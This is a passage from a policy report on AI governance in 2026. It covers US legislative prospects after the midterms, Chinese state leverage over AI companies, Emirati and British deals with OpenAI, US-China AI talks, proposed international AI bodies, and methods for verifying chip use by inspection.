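A verifier would also have an incentive to be lenient, because the developer chooses who verifies it. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies, with the evaluators paid from a common fund. Random assignment would weaken the incentive more than disclosing conflicts of interest would. But it would be hard to arrange at first, because few organisations are qualified and many of their experts used to work for the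 companies.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027, and they can use some of their new powers without the president's signature. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block nominees. A committee could subpoena the unpublished testing framework or make officials explain under oath how they approved GPT-5.6.

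Passing a new law is harder. By September, the FRONTIER Act had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). An unfinished bill lapses when a Congress ends, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one. Committees must then approve a text, and leaders must schedule a vote. The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, but opponents in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Both houses must pass the same text.

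On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. The president could still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

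Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. The direction is plausible, but the timetable looks too fast because Trump took care to rule out this kind of approval in his June order. A law with audits and an emergency power is more likely to pass, since it already has Republican sponsors and would give companies the preemption they want.

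Supporters could also attach the rules to a bill that the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days, the only override of his first term.

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats should not wait until 2029, when they might have a president of their own party. The mandate from voters is less clear than Trahan suggests because, in Hashim's view, AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

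### When disasters produce regulators

A disaster can win a law votes that it would not otherwise get. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Until then, accountants had largely supervised one another, and a rival firm had just reviewed and approved Andersen's methods.

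Enron's collapse alone might not have led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. A Senate committee approved a stronger one on 18 June, and a week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. The Senate passed the stronger bill 97 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed the act on 30 July. It created the public board that still oversees financial auditors. Fees from listed companies pay for the board, so it did not depend on Congress staying interested.

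Congress, by contrast, never passed meaningful regulation of social media. It held years of hearings after the 2016 election over foreign propaganda and the misuse of personal data on Facebook and its competitors, but left the platforms mostly to judges and juries. The journalist Casey Newton warns Democrats against repeating this inaction with AI, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The parties disagreed about what had gone wrong with social media, with Democrats complaining of falsehoods and Republicans of censorship. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger rules.

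Some of the conditions that produced the board in 2002 also exist for AI. Members of both parties have bills ready, and they broadly agree that a model which escapes control or helps to build a weapon would be a disaster. But Enron's investors and employees had lost their savings, while the hacking incidents of 2026 hurt few people in a way that voters noticed. The dispute over state laws could also block a popular AI bill, as it blocked the privacy bill. If a serious accident happens before Congress settles that dispute, the president will probably act first, with export controls or emergency orders, and Congress will then have to decide which of those improvised measures to keep.

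## How other governments deal with AI companies

China has had binding national rules for public AI services since August 2023, while the US Congress has passed none. Chinese officials also still put informal pressure on companies. They sit on some companies' boards, decide who may import foreign chips and can stop engineers from boarding planes.

### The party and the state inside Chinese companies

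The Chinese Communist Party has branches, often called party cells, in most large private companies. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) cites an official count of 1.6 million in 2023. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had about 200 cells with more than 7,000 members in 2018. A cell teaches party policy to staff, watches for disloyalty and checks that the company follows regulations. In some companies it also helps to obtain state money or influences executives' decisions. *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Aifang Ma) treats the cells as a less overt way of regulating than formal rules.

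A special management share is the Chinese version of a golden share. The one at ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary gave a board seat to Wu Shugang, a party member, who has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over media content, according to AsiaFundManagers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*. An arm of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary (The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent*). Von Carnap thinks such shares are few and mainly serve to control content and data. None of his confirmed cases involves the newer companies that specialise in AI models.

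State funds invest in those companies more often. In August, *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, traced the owners of five leading developers.

| Company | Who controls it | State capital |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, with an 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot AI | Its founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, through 18 government bodies |
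| MiniMax | Its founder, through shares with extra votes | None reported |
| StepFun | Unclear after a restructuring | Shanghai state investors, share not yet known |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

None of Moonshot's 18 government investors appears on its share register, because they all invested through funds and partnerships. The state's stake in DeepSeek is tiny, but it was the only outside stake with voting rights after the company's first fundraising in June. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised (Dina, in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The commercial investors cannot sell their shares for five years.

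State companies joined DeepSeek's second funding round in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the new investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and that state-owned China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the vehicle's money. That gives China Mobile an indirect stake of about 1.3%. State ownership of DeepSeek is growing but is still far too small to explain the government's power over the company.

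### Permission to launch, sell abroad and travel

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must register the service with the internet regulator. The company first tests the model under a 2024 technical standard, using at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. Provincial officials check the results and run their own tests, and then the national regulator decides. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

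China's tests mostly cover political content, unlike the NSA's tests for hacking ability. They apply only to services for the public in China. A company can train a model and use it internally without registering it, so officials can use this procedure to block a domestic launch but not to stop training.

China's internet regulator has become more important. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes an earlier period when the science ministry led AI policy and the internet regulator was marginal. Regulators' informal powers have also grown. Officials held 11,159 formal interviews with companies in 2024, up from 8,608 in 2022, according to von Carnap. At these meetings, they tell executives what to change to avoid a penalty. Most of the interviews probably had nothing to do with AI.

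In 2026 Chinese officials turned to controlling what AI technology leaves the country. In April the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In the early summer the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including open ones and some not yet released (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). Officials also discussed making any leak of secret AI technology a national security offence.

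The draft export rules of 16 October, which were open for comment until 15 November, were milder. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that they cover 23 AI technologies, including large language models, but exempt foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website or app. A company would need permission to license a model abroad or install it on foreign servers. Models that anyone may download would get a licence automatically. Within a week of the draft, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

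Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have also needed permission to travel abroad. In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). New published rules widened officials' power to stop technology staff from leaving the country (CNews' *Нечего шастать* (2026)). American companies are partly protected from their government because researchers can resign and go elsewhere, but Chinese researchers who resign may find that their best alternatives are in countries they cannot visit. The policy could backfire, since Bloomberg suggests that ambitious young researchers may leave before they are important enough for officials to notice.

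### Who gets the computing power

Chinese local governments subsidise computing power through vouchers that companies spend at approved data centres. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) reports that Shanghai offered 6 billion yuan (about $870 million) in vouchers in 2025, covering up to the full cost of renting computing power for companies in favoured fields. Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan to more than 40 companies. Its largest grant was 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), which matters a lot to a small start-up but very little to a company training a frontier model.

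Large Chinese companies care more about imported chips, which they need both American and Chinese approval to buy. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing then held up the purchases. In July 2026 it told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some if they stated how many they wanted and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The total might be under 200,000, less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026).

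By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200 chips (Moon, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026)). Washington had reportedly licensed each company to buy up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)). Beijing wants its companies to have enough computing power to compete, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips so that the domestic industry can improve. AI companies that get worse chips as a result are put at a disadvantage by a policy meant to help chipmakers.

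### Are Chinese AI companies arms of the state?

American officials and commentators often assume that Chinese AI companies do whatever the government wants. Nye and Sun make the most sophisticated case for a similar view, arguing that the companies now adopt the state's aims before being told to, because they depend on it for computing power and saw what happened to earlier companies that did not. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York without official approval, and the regulator later fined it 8 billion yuan. Officials also stopped the share listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and then fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan.

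Nye and Sun's main modern examples are DeepSeek, which gave Chinese chipmakers early access to a new model, and Zhipu, which trained a model on 100,000 Huawei chips. But the United States had put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025, so it could not legally buy the best American chips and would have had reason to use Huawei's whatever Chinese officials thought. The argument has this problem whenever a company's interests coincide with the state's, because an observer can then infer little from the company's behaviour about which it was serving.

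Cases in which the interests conflict are better evidence. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 at officials' urging, but went back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. The companies asked for more than twice as many H200 chips as Beijing would allow. Manus moved abroad and sold itself to an American company, although its founders must have known that Beijing might object. In September 2026 the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot because Anthropic had alleged that they were sending sensitive user data to its Claude models (The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*). Anthropic competes with both companies and the allegation is unproven, but an arm of the state would have little reason to send Chinese users' sensitive data to an American company.

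The evidence on Chinese AI companies' military work is mixed. The Cairo Review found no sign that Chinese AI developers were deeply involved with the armed forces, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But in June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. American law defines such companies broadly, so a listing is weak evidence that a company builds weapons. Chinese military contracts are also hard for outsiders to see.

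Chinese companies seem to pursue commercial aims until officials insist otherwise. The state makes the final decision on public launches and foreign deals, partly under statutes and partly through pressure that no company could realistically challenge in court. That puts China somewhere between the second and third paths, closer to the second. Beijing has little reason to go further. The Cairo Review expects it to consider a takeover only in an extreme case, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable company that resisted guidance. Even then, it expects Beijing to try tighter licensing and direct instructions first.

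### An Emirati bargain and a British one

A government without a leading AI company of its own cannot order one to do much. It can offer cheap energy, land with permits, investment, public data, access to its market, or its ministries as early customers. In return it usually asks for access to the best models, data centres on its own soil and some say over safety. Energy and money give it strong leverage because AI companies are short of both. Public data is valuable only if the company can't get something similar elsewhere.

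The United Arab Emirates had energy and money. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster planned as part of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle would operate it. G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser, so it is hard to separate the company from the state.

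OpenAI got a very large site that somebody else would pay to build. The Emirates got a route to chips it had struggled to import, and a prominent place in the AI industry. It also promised Washington that it would invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates, and would stop American technology from reaching third countries. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments under American pressure. Neither side announced anything that gave the Emirates a say over which models OpenAI trains or releases.

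Britain had less energy to spare, but it had a government institute that companies respected. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a memorandum on AI in public services, infrastructure and safety. OpenAI agreed to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute and to look at investing in British data centres. The government offered to help find uses for OpenAI's models in the public sector. In September OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, and said it would explore using up to 8,000 chips in early 2026. A month later the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT.

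| | Stargate UAE | British memorandum with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the state offered | Energy, land, capital, investment in the United States, security promises | Public-sector users, help with sites, expert testers |
| What the state sought | Local computing power and a supply of advanced chips | Technical information on safety, investment, research jobs |
| What OpenAI gained | A huge site at little cost to itself | A government customer and political goodwill |
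| What could undo it | Refusal of an American export licence | Either side losing interest, since the memorandum is not legally binding |

The British government got more influence over safety than the Emirates did, for much less money, but it will keep that influence only as long as OpenAI finds the arrangement useful. Britain's AI Security Institute can tell the company about a dangerous flaw before a launch but can't make it delay the launch. The Emirates got data centres, which they will still have if the relationship breaks down, although the centres may be short of new chips.

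### Washington's part in other countries' deals

The American government is effectively a third party to these agreements. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to many other countries, including the Emirates. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American designs and equipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed a general system that would have sorted countries into three groups and limited how many chips the middle group could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and instead bargained with governments one at a time, which let it ask each for something different.

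Washington keeps lasting influence by licensing chip exports in instalments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. At about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use some 70 megawatts, or 7% of the planned one-gigawatt site's capacity. G42 will therefore need many more approvals, though OpenAI and other American companies at the site can seek their own. Even a finished data centre will need new chips, because they go out of date within a few years. Washington therefore keeps much of its bargaining power after construction, unlike the mining companies Raymond Vernon described, which lost theirs once they had built a mine.

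Washington can also restrict the model instead of the chips. It did this in June with Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In early July only selected American organisations could use Mythos, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. That meant a foreign hospital couldn't use it to look for flaws in its own software. American spies were reportedly using it to find weaknesses in other countries' networks. A similar order could stop Britain's institute from testing a model even if the company wanted the tests.

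American officials sometimes tie access to technology to other disputes. Britain and the United States signed a technology partnership during Trump's state visit in September 2025. By December the United States had suspended work on it, reportedly over British positions on trade, including food standards and a tax on large technology companies. A partner that depends on American models and chips has to expect similar pressure.

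### How allies responded

The June order gave allied governments a reason to speed up plans that most of them already had. The European Union's main plan is a €20 billion fund to help pay for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. EU governments approved the necessary legal changes in January 2026. Even if private investors doubled the fund, it would equal about 6% of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing power.

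The gigafactories would probably use mostly Nvidia chips, so they would protect European users from a cloud provider that had to cut them off, but not from an American decision to stop selling chips. Full independence would also require European chips and a European model. The leading European developer is France's Mistral, in which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025. The French armed forces agreed in January 2026 to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral's models are behind the American and Chinese leaders, but an army might reasonably accept a weaker model if no foreign government can switch it off.

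Other countries are backing their own developers. Kalash mentions reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has used publicly funded computing power. South Korea supplied chips to five teams competing to build a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model used components from Alibaba's Qwen.

A cheaper option, as Naver's choice suggests, is to download a free Chinese model. The Cairo Review argues that incidents like the Fable order make such models more attractive abroad, because Washington cannot withdraw them. Beijing cannot withdraw a downloaded model either, but it could stop Chinese companies from releasing new ones, though the automatic licences in its October draft make this less likely for now. A country that wants to be safe from both governments has to keep older models that it can run itself, and accept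 that they will fall behind newer ones.

European officials can also use the AI Act to restrict a model in a large market, which gives them some bargaining power over American companies. But threatening to exclude a model from Europe gives them none if the US government has already barred its export.

### What this suggests about the United States

The Chinese case shows that a government can have final authority over releases while owning almost none of a company, and that the company may still compete hard for profit. This is evidence that state control need not end in nationalization. The case also suggests that a worried government may start by restricting foreign access. Washington restricted foreigners' access to two models and Beijing drafted rules on transferring models abroad, but neither is known to have stopped a frontier training run. If American officials want more control, limits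 on foreign staff and foreign sales seem likelier next steps than buying shares.

China's example is weak grounds for a forecast about the United States, because the two political systems are so different. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one court. A Chinese company would have no independent court to turn to, and its founder might disappear from public view for months, as Alibaba's Jack Ma did after criticising regulators in 2020. American voters can also replace the officials who apply the pressure, so an arrangement that is stable in China because nobody can challenge it might not survive an American election.

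The countries also influence one another, so their policies are not independent evidence. According to the Reuters report, Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos when they discussed restricting their own models. When two governments seem to reach the same conclusion, in some cases one is probably reacting to the other. The Cairo Review warns that each side takes the other's controls as proof of a military project. If Beijing took over DeepSeek, advocates of an American national project would have their best argument yet, even if Beijing had acted for reasons specific to China.

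## Negotiations among states and proposals for international bodies

Governments hesitate to restrict their own AI companies because foreign competitors might catch up. An agreement between the United States and China would remove much of that worry, and in 2026 the two governments began meeting about AI. By early December they had agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not limited what companies may train or release, and no international body had power over training or release.

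### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would help the United States learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides can find the meetings useful without expecting a treaty.

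Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, discussed trade and AI with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry treats the AI talks as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Negotiators can therefore trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a dispute over tariffs could also stop the AI talks.

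Days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

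Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

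After returning home, Bessent made a bigger claim, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same sentence he spoke more narrowly of "major military actions". The difference is large, because a drone's choice of target is a military decision but may not be a major action. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions.

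Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the leaders left the chip dispute unresolved. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Neither government has announced a seat for companies. But if a model escaped, its developer would probably know first, so the incident channel can work quickly only if companies alert their governments promptly.

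### The United Nations and the AI summits

One of the two AI bodies the UN set up in August 2025 is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report. Some members come from the private sector, and the members' term runs until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The UN's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). China gave up little by voting in favour, since the panel cannot restrict Chinese companies. The American vote is more informative because the United States opposed a body that only writes reports.

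The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, and ended with a summary by its two chairs, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The non-binding summary covers unequal access to AI, human rights and child protection. Companies could attend and speak, but the programme gave governments two hours in the opening plenary and other groups one hour (eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Business groups asked for infrastructure, skills and wider access to computing power and data, according to AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

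Companies have had a bigger role at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. At that first summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves. No other international meeting has come as close to restricting training, although the companies can change their limits.

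Later summits turned to other subjects. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. In New Delhi a year later, the companies made new promises about usage data and testing in more languages. In the summer of 2026, France and other advanced economies concentrated on child safety, supply chains and the sharing of incident reports, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Meanwhile, China was building its own network, and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026).

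### Proposed institutions

Researchers have proposed much stronger bodies, most of them modelled on older ones. Where a proposal does not specify voting rules or funding, the table gives the arrangement used by the organisation it is modelled on, or the most likely arrangement.

| Institution | Members | Votes | Money | Enforcement | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Ideally every state with large data centres | One per state on a 35-member board | Dues, mostly by national income | Inspections, then referral to the UN Security Council | Open their sites to inspectors |
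| Chips for regulation | Chip exporters and their customers | Consensus among exporters | Small budget for a registry | No advanced chips for states that do not comply | Can buy chips if their state complies |
| Allied partnership | The United States and its allies | Probably an American majority | Governments and companies | Control of the shared sites | Partners whose own projects it later absorbs |
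| Middle-power project | States other than the United States and China | Shared among members | Pooled public money | Members can lose access to the model | Contractors and suppliers of data |
| Research centre like CERN | Any state that joins | One per state | By national income | None over outsiders | Suppliers |
| Consortium like Intelsat | Most states | By investment and use | Members invest and share returns | Members must consult before building a rival | Part-owner and manager |
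| Worldwide shareholding | Anyone who buys shares | By class of share | Investors | The host country's laws | Decide, within those laws |

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University develops the institutions in the first three rows in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He begins with national rules under which companies would notify regulators of large training runs, and later perhaps need approval for them. An International AI Agency would then check that each country's regulation was effective. It would start by testing models with the national safety institutes and would try out data centre inspections last.

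The model for an international AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons to make sure they do not build any. The recognised nuclear powers need not open their weapons programmes to it. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to inspect the countries leading in AI, and two of them, the United States and China, could veto any punishment in the Security Council.

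Belfield proposes rewarding countries that comply, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did by offering help with civilian nuclear power to countries that renounced the bomb. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Every chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would track each chip from owner to owner. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the goods under international nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

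This bargain would work best on countries that want foreign chips and cannot make their own, such as the Gulf states, and less well on China. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own chip industry, although he thought that industry was many years behind. Chinese AI companies want more imported chips than Beijing permits, so the offer would appeal to them more than to their government.

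In the allied partnership, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at a few well-guarded sites. The partnership would begin as a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining separate projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expected companies to join because they would need the money, since a training run in 2030 might require tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. But by late 2026 Anthropic had committed sums on that scale by itself, so the richest American companies need allied governments' money less than Belfield expected.

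Other countries need partners much more. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build a frontier model together. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The cost of a leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could pay that, but they would have to keep paying because a model falls behind within months.

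The proposal also depends on researchers returning home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of the 87 presumably live in California and might not want to leave. The proposal's warning that a foreign supplier could cut off access proved correct seven months later, when Washington restricted Fable.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for an international AI laboratory because 25 countries run it together and have done so peacefully for decades. Its founding treaty bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory modeled on CERN would have to either publish dangerous methods or give up the openness that makes CERN attractive. CERN's yearly budget would also cover less than a third of that $6.6 billion training run.

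Intelsat, an international consortium, began putting communications satellites into orbit in 1965. Each member invested and voted in proportion to its use of the system. Comsat, the private company that represented the United States, at first held a 61% share and managed the satellites. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States gave up control gradually, after others had joined, and it might accept a similar arrangement for AI more easily than equal votes. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system, and an AI consortium without China would leave the main rivalry in place.

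In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) prefers something close to the present arrangement. He would leave AGI development to one or more private companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government could still block a product or halt development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

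Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 one-vote shares, 99 ten-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share, the owner of that last share would get 0.1% of the profits and about 35% of the votes, so wide ownership would not guarantee wide control. Bostrom's main argument is that foreigners who own part of the leading company have less reason to race against it, and that courts have protected shareholders since long before an AI treaty was possible.

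Anthropic's listing in November is a partial test of Bostrom's model, because foreigners can buy shares but cannot gain control of the company. Foreign funds, including Singapore's GIC, already owned part of the company in June, and this did not stop the Commerce Department from cutting off foreign users. Bostrom's model spreads the profits, but the host government would still have final authority.

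### What inspectors can and cannot check

Chips are the best starting point for verification because a frontier model needs so many of them. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, to a hidden site. An inspector who looks for *n* randomly chosen chips finds at least one missing with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 95% for 300 chips. But this check would not detect chips that were never registered, such as ones the country smuggled in or made itself.

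Auditors can also test what chips are doing without seeing the data. In one method Belfield describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer late. Reply times can also show how far away a chip could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

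Large data centres are hard to hide. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need 200 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 chips needs only 20 megawatts and looks like many ordinary businesses. Energy use also does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors on site can compare the chips with the records and look for tampering. They are much more likely to catch a secret training run if they visit often. If a run takes 100 days and any visit during that time would expose it, inspectors who make two surprise visits a year on random dates have a 47% chance of catching it. With twelve visits, the chance is 98%.

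Software is much harder to check. An inspector cannot prove that nobody has copied a finished model. An inspector also cannot tell from outside whether a human approved a drone strike, so neither government could verify the military promise that Bessent described. More efficient training would also weaken a treaty, just as it weakens the thresholds in national laws. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, and a treaty that counted only very large sites would miss it. Belfield accepts that all these proposals would be much less persuasive if progress stopped depending on computing power.

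### Two rivals limit their own companies

Suppose Washington and Beijing both come to fear models that can do AI research without people, and negotiate a cap on the size of training runs. Washington proposes inspections and a cap at the size of the largest runs so far, which would preserve the American lead, and it wants to keep its chip controls. Beijing wants the chip controls lifted first and enough time for its companies to catch up.

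American analysts know how many chips Nvidia has legally sold to China, but they have to guess how many more smugglers have brought in and Chinese factories have made. Chinese analysts can watch American construction sites by satellite and read the companies' stock market filings, but they cannot see what the NSA does with a model.

Beijing could quickly impose the deal on its companies through the registration rules and private meetings it already uses. An American president would need either a treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate or an ordinary law, and a company could go to court to challenge an order issued without one. The United States would therefore have more trouble committing to the deal than China would, but China would find it harder to prove that it was complying.

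The talks would probably stall over access to data centres that also do military work. An inspector who can confirm what a training run is doing may learn enough to copy it. Even a signed deal could collapse within a few weeks. For example, American intelligence might report an undeclared site, Beijing might say the site only runs chatbots and refuse a visit, and Washington might then release its companies from the cap. The companies could resume training the same day because the chips would still be in place, whereas a country that has scrapped its missiles needs years to rebuild them.

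### Allies and companies set standards first

Countries that already trust each other's testers would reach an agreement more easily. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord negotiate a common set of tests with the United States, Britain and the European Union. The companies want to take each test once, rather than in every country, and with a short deadline. Allied governments remember Fable and want guaranteed access to any model that passes. The United States offers to share results but refuses to let foreign governments veto an American release.

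Much of this is easy to verify, because British and American testers can run the same test on the same model and compare results. They would know much less about how a company uses unreleased models internally.

The guarantee of access would be the hardest part, because it would limit the president's power over exports. Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies, and allies would know that Washington would decide what counts as one. The arrangement could fail when a Chinese company releases a free model as good as one the testers are holding back. The American developer would launch its model at once, its competitors would follow, and the tests would become a formality.

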